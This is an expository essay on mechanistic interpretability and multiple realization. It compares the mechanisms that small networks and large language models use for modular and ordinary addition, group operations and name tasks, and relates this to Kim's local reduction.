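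The main Pizza network, unlike the main Clock network, had constant attention, so it always drew equally on both numbers. Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two designs by replacing each attention pattern *M* with α*M* + (1−α)*J*, where *J* is a table of ones. They call α the attention rate, and it runs from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention. As they raised it, one-layer networks changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks changed at a higher attention rate. Their explanation is that added width makes linear layers more powerful but helps attention less, since an attention weight is still a single number.

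The architecture influences which procedure a network learns but doesn't determine it. The researchers obtained a clear Pizza network after several tries using ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, eight times the usual. Other networks seemed to lie between Clock and Pizza, perhaps with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. So a single network may use both procedures, as well as several copies of one.

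These two procedures cover only part of what the networks did. Zhong and colleagues restricted most of their analysis to networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles, which made up 34% of the one-layer networks and about 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. The other embeddings included straight lines and three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the methods those networks used for later study. Their standard for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may not have been very different from the included ones.

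### From sums to shuffles

Adding modulo 59 is one example of combining the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, in which one element changes nothing and every element has another that undoes it. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, called *S*₅. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

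*A Toy Model of Universality* extends the rotation method to every finite group. The extended method uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The proposed algorithm looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal entries. This total is highest when *c* is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, each frequency is a separate representation, and the total is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), twice the Clock's score.

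The researchers trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four random starting points each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. But the representations varied from one starting point to the next, even with identical data and architecture. In 50 runs on *S*₅, most networks used two representations, some used more, and one representation never appeared. The researchers had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but the networks often did not. They took these results as evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles, and against strong universality, meaning that they share the same circuits. They concluded that studying one network is not enough to understand the others.

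Similarly, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies a network uses for modular addition to its random initial weights. For groups in general, *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover only after training a network which representations it uses.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up for shuffles of five and six cards but came to a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron responded to a shuffle in one of a few fixed ways, depending on the shuffle's coset. A coset is the set of shuffles made by combining one fixed shuffle with every member of a smaller group within the full group of shuffles. For example, the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1 form a coset.

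One of their example neurons helps determine whether the combined shuffle moves a card from place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to some place *j*, and the second moves the card in some place *i* to place 1. The combined shuffle therefore moves the card from place 5 to place 1 only if *i* = *j*. The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first shuffle when *j* is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the second when *i* is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The two numbers cancel exactly when *i* = *j*.

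The neuron is therefore silent when the card moves from 5 to 1. It is also silent when the total is negative, but another neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. The two neurons respond only if the card has *not* moved from 5 to 1, so when either one responds, the network can rule out the shuffles in that coset. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and finishing places identify any of the 120 shuffles. Stander and colleagues supported this account with causal experiments on the networks. They openly acknowledged the disagreement, which they took to show how hard it is to be confident about an interpretation even in a very simple setting.

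### Are cosets and representations rivals?

These two accounts may describe the same thing. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, point out that a representation's matrices merely rearrange the vectors within certain small sets. In *S*₅, one such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each shuffle rearranges them in the same way as the cards. A neuron that measures where one vector has gone therefore takes one of only a few values, depending on the coset. That neuron also computes with the representation's matrices, so researchers can find both patterns in the same weights.

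They tested the combined account by writing a program that takes a network's weights and the explanation and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would establish the accuracy without any understanding of the network, but a good explanation should let the program guarantee high accuracy with less computation. For *S*₅, the program ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

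The guarantee was weaker for the other 55% of networks, which could mean that they work differently or that the account leaves out some details. But the test shows that both earlier accounts were incomplete. It also makes *S*₅ a poor example of networks learning two unrelated methods, since the two research groups studied the same kind of network and disagreed about how to describe it.

### One abstract algorithm

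*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar argument about the Clock and the Pizza. It compares what the networks do with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result that lets us break a calculation into smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because each remainder picks out a coset and 10 is the only number in both.

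Modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the response of a neuron that follows it depends only on the remainder on division by 6. Numbers with the same remainder form a coset. Because 67 is prime, there are no such cosets modulo 67, and the same wave does not repeat exactly within the 67 numbers. The neuron still responds to a group of numbers at nearby points in the wave's cycle, which the paper calls an approximate coset. The paper proves that if the first-layer neurons follow such waves, each responds on an approximate coset that contains the right answer. Neurons at other frequencies respond on other approximate cosets, and the network adds up their contributions until one answer stands out.

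The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus *n*. Suppose that a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random, and that each contributes a wave of height 1 to the scores. Then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ*m*, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For *n* = 59, a 90% probability and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. In experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. Replacing the neurons in many networks with fitted waves did not lower accuracy, though later layers of transformers also needed waves that depend on the sum *a*+*b*. When the modulus was 66, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

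This unifies the networks at a fairly abstract level. The paper compares its algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with a queue or a linked list, and accepts that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the same features very differently. So the algorithm does not determine whether the score of the right answer depends on *a*−*b*. Whether the two circuits are one realizer or two depends on the level at which we count.

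The description is abstract, but a memorised table, which has no waves, would not satisfy it. It may also apply to some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside, because it concerns neuron activity, not the shape of the embeddings. The extension to other groups is more speculative. The paper connects its approximate cosets with the exact ones that Stander and colleagues found, and conjectures that every group will show something similar, but it did not test any groups between these two extremes.

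### The same shape inside

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza networks of 2023 use the same kind of internal representation. They studied the total input to each first-layer neuron before the neuron applies its fixed function. Each total is roughly a wave in *a* plus a wave of the same frequency in *b*, and each wave's phase determines where it peaks. The researchers took all the neurons of one frequency together and examined the shape their totals form as *a* and *b* vary.

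They proved that under certain assumptions there are two possibilities. If the two phases are the same in every neuron, the shape is a disc, with coordinates

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*).

This point is twice the Pizza's midpoint. If the phases are independent, the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb*, sin *wb*). Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put both in one class. In Zhong and colleagues' account of the Clock, attention has already added the angles by this stage, so the shape should be a circle, which the theorem rules out.

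The researchers then downloaded the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both contained a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each. The researchers also trained hundreds of new networks and counted the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in their shapes. Networks with either ordinary or constant attention mostly had discs in the first layer. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, had a torus. The researchers think the Clock that Zhong and colleagues described is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

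The downloaded networks are strong evidence because the original distinction rested on them. But the theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions about neurons, and the paper's appendix mentions exceptions. With ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons also follow a wave that depends on *a*+*b*, as the Clock predicts. The paper describes attention here as a weak way of multiplying, which the network does not use for all its neurons. This multiplication may play only a minor role, but that would not mean the Clock never occurs.

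The paper's comparison on the 2023 measures also gives mixed results. It uses a statistic that is zero when two groups of networks have the same distribution on a measure. Networks with ordinary and constant attention were only 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance, but 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity, which the paper's own table labels a very strong difference. The paper's claim that the two are very close under all metrics is therefore hard to accept. Its claim that neither measure always separates them is better supported. All the evidence concerns modular addition, and most of it concerns what enters the first layer of neurons, so it does not establish that everything after that point is the same.

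A later paper, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), gives a reason for caution about the measures themselves. It examined networks trained to add modulo 31 with several learning rules. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every case, much higher than in the 2023 Clock network. This counts against the Pizza but does not single out the Clock, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high values in networks with a torus. The paper also reports that how well a formula fits the scores cannot settle the matter alone. The Clock's formula explained 81% of the variation in scores constructed to follow the Pizza exactly, and the Pizza's formula did equally well on constructed Clock scores. The researchers got a clearer result by fitting the Clock's formula first and then measuring how much the Pizza's added. It added 0.19 to the fraction of variation explained for the constructed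 Pizza scores, and at most 0.0012 for the trained networks.

Two other papers examine the assumption that each neuron follows a single frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes how this happens in a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron's weights begin as a mixture of many frequencies, and training gradually removes all but one. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that this need not happen if the network has only one neuron. An earlier proof that networks come to use such waves assumes at least 4(*p*−1) neurons for modulus *p*, or 232 for modulus 59, so the counterexample does not contradict it. The counterexample does show that the pattern on which the unifying accounts rely depends on the network's size as well as the task.

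## Shared and differing mechanisms in language models

Unlike the small networks trained only to add modulo 59 or 113, a language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict text, and it uses the same weights to write letters and computer code. Researchers can train a small network thousands of times from different starting points, but they can study only the few large language models that exist. Three groups have traced how such models add. Two of them studied some of the same models but described their findings in different terms.

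### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion weights each. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three read each of these numbers as a single token, as the small networks did.

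A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These periods suit decimal numbers, since a circle with period 10 records the last digit and a circle with period 2 records whether the number is even. The researchers added a circle with period 100 and a line that grows with the number. A circle and a line together make a helix, and they use that word for the whole set. A number *a* then has nine coordinates: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

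To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum such as 12 + 59 and replaced the activations for the first number with those the fitted helix gives for 36. They measured how much this raised the score of 95, the answer to 36 + 59. For comparison, they copied in the actual activations for 36 and, in a separate test, only their components along the nine directions that capture most of the variation in the activations. The table gives each method's average increase at its best layer, for addition and four other tasks.

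| Task | Actual activations | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the actual activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the fit's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the whole layer. But the helix does worse than the nine main directions on the last three tasks, so GPT-J probably represents numbers in other ways too.

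Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a block of neurons. In GPT-J, a few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the final position. The neurons of layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and the neurons of layers 19 to 27 turn the sum's helix into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the sums when the researchers held the rest at their average values.

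Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock. The Clock differs from the Pizza in how a network gets from two positions on a circle to the position of their sum, and they could not isolate this step. They infer it from the helices before and after it, but a Pizza network also ends up with the position of the sum, so this evidence is consistent with both. The account fits worst in Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition. The helix for the sum had less effect there than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

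GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that it does not add column by column. When it answered with a wrong number, the number was exactly 10 too small 45.7% of the time and exactly 10 too large 27.9% of the time. Forgetting a carry would make an answer 10 too small, but answers that were 10 too small were no more common when the last digits added up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the final stage, where answers that differ by 10 receive similar scores.

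### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They concluded that these models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. Their study covered all four basic operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B.

They first copied activations from one problem's run into another's, one head or block of neurons at a time, to find the parts that affected the answer. They kept these parts and replaced everything else with average values. The remaining circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer on problems the full model got right. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

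They then looked at when each of these neurons responds. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. It is one of several neurons that raise the score of 158 for 226 − 68. Others respond when, for example, one of the numbers in the problem is even or falls within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call each such rule a heuristic. No single heuristic determines the answer, but several together can. For example, if one favours answers between 90 and 100 and another favours answers that end in 5, only 95 satisfies both.

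About 91% of the important neurons matched a type of heuristic on the researchers' list. This figure is a little generous, because the researchers wrote the list by hand and counted a 60% overlap as a match. Their interventions are better evidence. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems to which the heuristic applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Disabling the neurons relevant to a particular problem harmed performance much more than disabling the same number of other neurons.

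Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of training. They found that the heuristics built up gradually, with no switch between mechanisms like the small network's change from memorised sums to rotation. At every stage they tested, disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

### A rough path and an exact one

The third account is of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for the model that replaced its neurons with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they traced which features caused which others to respond. They then changed the corresponding activations in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

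The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. On the rough path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. This method works as long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5. The researchers' simplified diagram contains no carry step.

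Features that combine a final 6 with a final 9 act as entries in a memorised table of single-digit sums. An intermediate step of this kind is needed because a neuron that adds up one input from each digit and responds when the total passes a threshold cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which supply the same four inputs in different pairs but do not make 5.

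The same table entry is also active on inputs that aren't plain sums. It helps the model produce the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is unusually good evidence that one part of a model contributes to a capability across very different inputs.

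When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found the same features active in this conversation as before. So asking a model how it adds is a poor way to find out whether it satisfies a process definition.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so a difference in models can't explain their disagreement. Much of it comes from describing the models at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark start from how a model represents numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues start from when its neurons respond. A neuron that reads a circular representation of numbers with period 10 and responds only above a threshold will respond to sums that end in, say, 4, 5 or 6. Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a heuristic about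 the last digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku looks similar, with one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size.

But the accounts differ on whether the model has a single procedure for addition or a collection of separate rules, which affects what we can infer from a test score. If the model uses separate rules, success on one sum is evidence only about other sums that rely on the same rules, so these heuristics fall between a single procedure and a memorised table. Nikankin and colleagues argue that waves are only part of the mechanism, and the helix's weaker results on multiplication and division support their argument. We won't know whether the model uses one procedure or many rules for addition below 100 until someone isolates the step that combines the two numbers.

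It is also hard to say whether Claude 3.5 Haiku adds differently from GPT-J. Lindsey and colleagues used features from a substitute model, whereas the other groups used neurons and fitted waves, so any apparent difference could come from the methods. There is a firmer reason to expect different realizers in models that split numbers into tokens differently. Gemma-2-9B reads every digit as a separate token, so it has to combine digits in a way that GPT-J does not. Nikankin and colleagues accept that their conclusions might not hold for such models. None of the three accounts covers sums as long as those in Paradigm's contest.

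### The same algorithm in different parts

Comparing models directly requires applying the same method to each. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this with the Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data but vary in size. They studied four simple tasks, including supplying the right name (as with Juana and Kristi) and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each model and stage of training, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

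The attention heads in these circuits changed roles during training. In a version with 160 million weights, one head began copying the right name into the answer after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. Other heads took over such jobs, and the model's performance did not get worse.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm for the name task stayed the same. In the finished model, some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name. The researchers measured how much the output depended on each of these links at many stages of training, in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. The measures were generally above 50% and showed no dramatic shifts. The smallest model tested did not use one type of head that the larger ones used to detect repetition.

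So the realizer of this ability changed if we identify it with particular heads, but not if we identify it with the algorithm. The evidence for a shared algorithm comes from one task in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that the results would differ for harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions.

Two models can also share an algorithm without having the same kinds of parts. The Mamba architecture has no attention heads and instead updates a running state as it reads text. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Universality* that most of the features they extracted from a Mamba model resembled features in a transformer. The two models also had similar circuits for induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern. For example, if "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" occurs again, the model predicts "B". One difference was that Mamba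 writes information about a token into its state one position late. The realizers must differ at the level of heads and states, but they may be the same at a more abstract level.

### Comparing model families

A more recent paper, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), compares circuits for modular arithmetic across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families and reports that they were between 52% and 82% similar in structure. It describes this as partial overlap and says that claims of universality would need much broader evidence.

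Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated circuits would be, and they may be quite similar. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components shared by all six. Of these, 14 were whole blocks of neurons. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block while relying on different neurons inside it.

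In the same study, circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to a task than circuits made of larger units, but only a small fraction of the neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. This is roughly what we would expect if a model used a bag of heuristics, with a different selection of rules for each problem. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of features were as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples. Whether two systems share a realizer therefore depends heavily on the size of the parts we compare.

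Features are also hard to compare between models. Researchers usually extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that each model gets its own dictionary, and the method doesn't match the entries in one dictionary to those in another. The paper therefore used a single fixed method to find where models from DeepSeek and Qwen represent the structure of computer code. The relevant layers came early in DeepSeek and late in Qwen. The two model families differ in where they represent the structure, but they could still compute it in the same way.

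*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) instead describes a method that uses the importance of each part in one model to predict, through a learned matrix, which parts matter in another. Training adjusts the matrix until the predicted circuit reproduces the second model's behaviour, with a penalty for including too many parts. This could save a lot of work by avoiding a search of the second model from scratch. However, a good prediction doesn't necessarily show that the two models share a mechanism, because training uses the second model's behaviour and the matrix may be partly responsible for the result. This is a milder form of the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with alignment maps.

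### Several circuits for one task

All these comparisons assume that each model has one circuit per task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this assumption with several versions of the same task, which kept the relation between question and answer but changed surface details, such as the number of people in a sentence. If a capability is defined by its inputs and outputs, all the versions test the same one.

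The circuit found for one version often failed on another version in the same model. In some pairs, only one of the two circuits failed on the other's version, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other. In other pairs, both circuits failed, which the paper treats as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms.

The study also measured how many connections the two circuits in each pair had in common, as a share of all the connections found in either. Across 136 pairs, the median was 0.45 when neither circuit could replace the other and 0.54 when each could replace the other. If each circuit had 100 connections, the first kind of pair would share about 62 and the second about 70. This small gap is another reason to be wary of structural similarity scores.

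For Kim, this is multiple realization within a single system. It also affects comparisons between systems. A circuit found on a mixture of versions may combine several mechanisms, so two models could seem to differ because the mixtures differ, even if both have the same mechanisms. A fairer comparison would test, for each version, whether its circuit plays the same role in both models.

### How much of a capability the studies explain

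The percentages in these studies measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues' 96% is the share of the right answer's score that a circuit preserves on problems the model already solves. It means the researchers found the parts that matter, but they may not have described those parts correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 86% concerns how GPT-J represents one of the two numbers. Tigges and colleagues set 80% in advance as the minimum for a circuit. None of these figures measures how much of a model's arithmetic or language ability researchers can explain.

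Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They also chose their examples partly because the method worked on them.

The range of tasks is also narrow. Apart from the poems and medical questions that Lindsey and colleagues explored prompt by prompt, most of the detailed work concerns short arithmetic problems or sentences in which the model must supply one name, year, pronoun or verb. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could learn, which makes comparison possible but leaves out abilities found only in large models.

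Tasks with a clean mathematical definition also seem easier to explain. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction* found that they had more compact circuits than natural-language tasks, whose circuits were more spread out and harder to divide into separate parts. If two models can both translate, there may therefore be no small circuit for translation in either, and researchers would have to compare much larger parts of the models.

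## How many networks one reduction covers

Language models seem to share mechanisms in some cases but not in others, so an account of one model may not hold for another. Kim (1992) addressed the same problem for pain in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, arguing that multiple realization limits each reduction to one type of system but does not rule reduction out. If pain is one state in humans and another in reptiles, physiologists can reduce it separately for each.

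### Reduction within a structure type

Putnam had attacked the claim that each kind of mental state goes with a single physical state in every creature that can have it. Kim replaced this with a weaker claim, the Structure-Restricted Correlation Thesis. Suppose a system has the mental property *M* at some time. According to the thesis, it then belongs to some structure type *S* and has some physical property *P*, and by law the members of *S* have *M* whenever they have *P*, and only then. The bridge laws therefore have the form

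*S* → (*M* ↔ *P*).

We have locally reduced a psychological theory for *S* if we can derive its laws, restricted to members of *S*, from physical theory and bridge laws like this. In 1992 Kim still stated reduction in terms of bridge laws, but he later tried to do without them.

Local reduction is common in physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of temperature, which is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but a somewhat different quantity in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate. Even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Few people conclude from this that physicists have failed to reduce temperature. The encyclopedia also reports Lewis's analogy that "the winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" contradict each other only until we add "this week" and "last week".

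Some philosophers thought it enough for *P* to guarantee *M*, even if *M* doesn't guarantee *P*. Kim objected that someone who designs a system to have certain mental states must control when they are absent as well as when they are present. He allowed *P* to be a disjunction of mechanisms if a system has several for the same state. The attention heads that supply names in GPT-2 small and their backups would be an example.

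These bridge laws are more informative about temporary states than about permanent abilities. A network holds a carry on some runs and not on others, so a researcher could be wrong in saying that it does so exactly when a certain activation pattern occurs. But if *S* contains only copies of one trained network, every member can add and has, say, 512 neurons. "Members of *S* can add if and only if they have 512 neurons" is then true, though having 512 neurons is not what realizes the ability. Researchers have to identify the realizer by its causal role, and the bridge law is informative about the ability only if *S* also includes networks that cannot add.

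### Which networks belong together?

Kim thought that biological species might be too broad to be structure types, and that one individual might belong to different types at different times. For networks, the narrowest candidate is a single set of weights. Even this covers many systems, because the weights can be copied exactly. Kim remarked that humans are probably less alike than cars of the same Chevrolet model. Copies of a network are more alike than those cars.

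A slightly wider type includes networks whose neurons come in a different order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders. An account that identifies a circuit's neurons by what each one receives and affects covers all of these orders, but one that identifies them by their positions in the layer would be wrong for most of them.

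Training can change a network's type. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied switched from memorising sums to computing them by rotation. In the Pythia models, the heads that copied names changed during training, but the algorithm seemed to stay the same. Two stages of training may therefore count as one type if we classify networks by algorithm, but as two if we classify them by which heads are involved.

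Networks that start from different random weights often use different frequencies for modular addition, but the same trigonometry works at any frequency. Modulo 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies and so 3,819,816 ways to choose five. One explanation covers all these choices, though the correct answer's margin over the others varies with the choice. We find out how broad a type of structure is by explaining one network of that type and seeing which details the explanation does not need.

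Networks with the same architecture and training data share a history and can still differ in structure. But history may be a good guide to structure, as ancestry is in biology. The best place to look for shared realizers is among networks that descend from the same trained weights.

### After fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a trained model, training it further on a narrower set of examples. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, examined whether this changes how a model tracks objects. They gave Llama-7B descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". The right answer is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects would be right about 14% of the time.

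They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. In each test, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average value. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | The 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
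| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 |

LoRA is a fine-tuning method that restricts how the weights can change. Random circuits with the same number of heads got almost nothing right. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72.

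The heads also seemed to do the same jobs as before fine-tuning. In Llama-7B, some heads find the position of the box in the list, others pass this position on, and a third group fetches the object at that position. The researchers copied activations from a run that asked about the third box into a run that asked about the first. If the heads carry positions, the model should name the third object in its own list, and the results largely matched this prediction in all four models. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads from Goat and FLoat into Llama-7B on the same questions raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models.

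This last experiment is the best evidence that the models share a realizer, because parts of one model worked inside another, but it covers only attention heads. Prakash and colleagues treated all the blocks of neurons as part of the circuit without examining them, and they note that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models. They report that Samyak Jain and colleagues similarly concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely alters the capabilities a model already has. Jain's experiments used transformers made with Tracr, a tool that turns a human-written program into network weights.

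Whether these four models belong to one structure type also depends on how we define the capability. If it requires 65% accuracy, all four have it, and the 72 heads are enough in each. If it requires 80%, only Goat and FLoat have it. Llama-7B has the same 72 heads but doesn't reach 80%, so a bridge law that mentioned only which heads are present would be false. A true law would also have to include how fine-tuning improved those heads.

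### Across model families

The evidence is more mixed beyond a single model's descendants. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test of whether two models work in the same way that doesn't require describing how they work. They make variants of each model by altering parts that do not matter for the task, then check whether two variants of one model resemble each other more closely than they resemble the other model. They measure resemblance by how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other. If the models work in the same way, the two variants should resemble each other more closely about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If they always do, the score is 0.

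They tried the test on transformers whose weights they had set by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Some of the networks sorted the numbers and others looked for duplicates. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting scored 0.01 against looking for duplicates. The score therefore seems to measure how much two methods differ as well as whether they differ.

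On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva conclude that an account of the Pythia model with 160 million weights would also work for the one with 2.8 billion. However, models in a family share much of their architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the task. The test does not require a description of the algorithm, but it relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.

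Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three separately trained models on the same task. All three preferred the right name to the wrong one on more than 99% of sentences. Xu disabled four kinds of attention head, one kind at a time, and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Heads that attend to the repeated name | Heads that attend to the right name |
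|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −82 | −1 | −33 | +7 |
| OLMo 1B | +6 | −3 | −32 | −17 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | +26 | −1 | +1 | −18 |

Pythia depended most on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the repeated name, and OLMoE on heads that attend to the correct name. None of the three depended much on induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. OLMo and OLMoE have similar training data and architectures, except that OLMoE uses only some of its weights for each token.

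These differences may overstate how differently the models work. In GPT-2 small, all four kinds of head are parts of one mechanism. If models share a mechanism but have backups for different parts of it, disabling one part at a time will make them look different. Pythia seems to have a backup. Disabling its heads that attend to the right name did no harm, but also disabling those that attend to the repeated name cut accuracy from 90.4% to 37.6%. In OLMoE, disabling the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy unchanged but greatly reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. But backups don't easily explain why disabling the previous-token heads improved OLMo and OLMoE, so some of the difference is probably real.

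### When do two realizers count as two?

Lists of parts are a poor basis for counting realizers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied two circuit-finding methods to the same tasks in the same models. The two circuits for a task shared only 23% of the parts found in either, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks shared 56%. A comparison of two models based on such lists could therefore reflect the search method more than the models.

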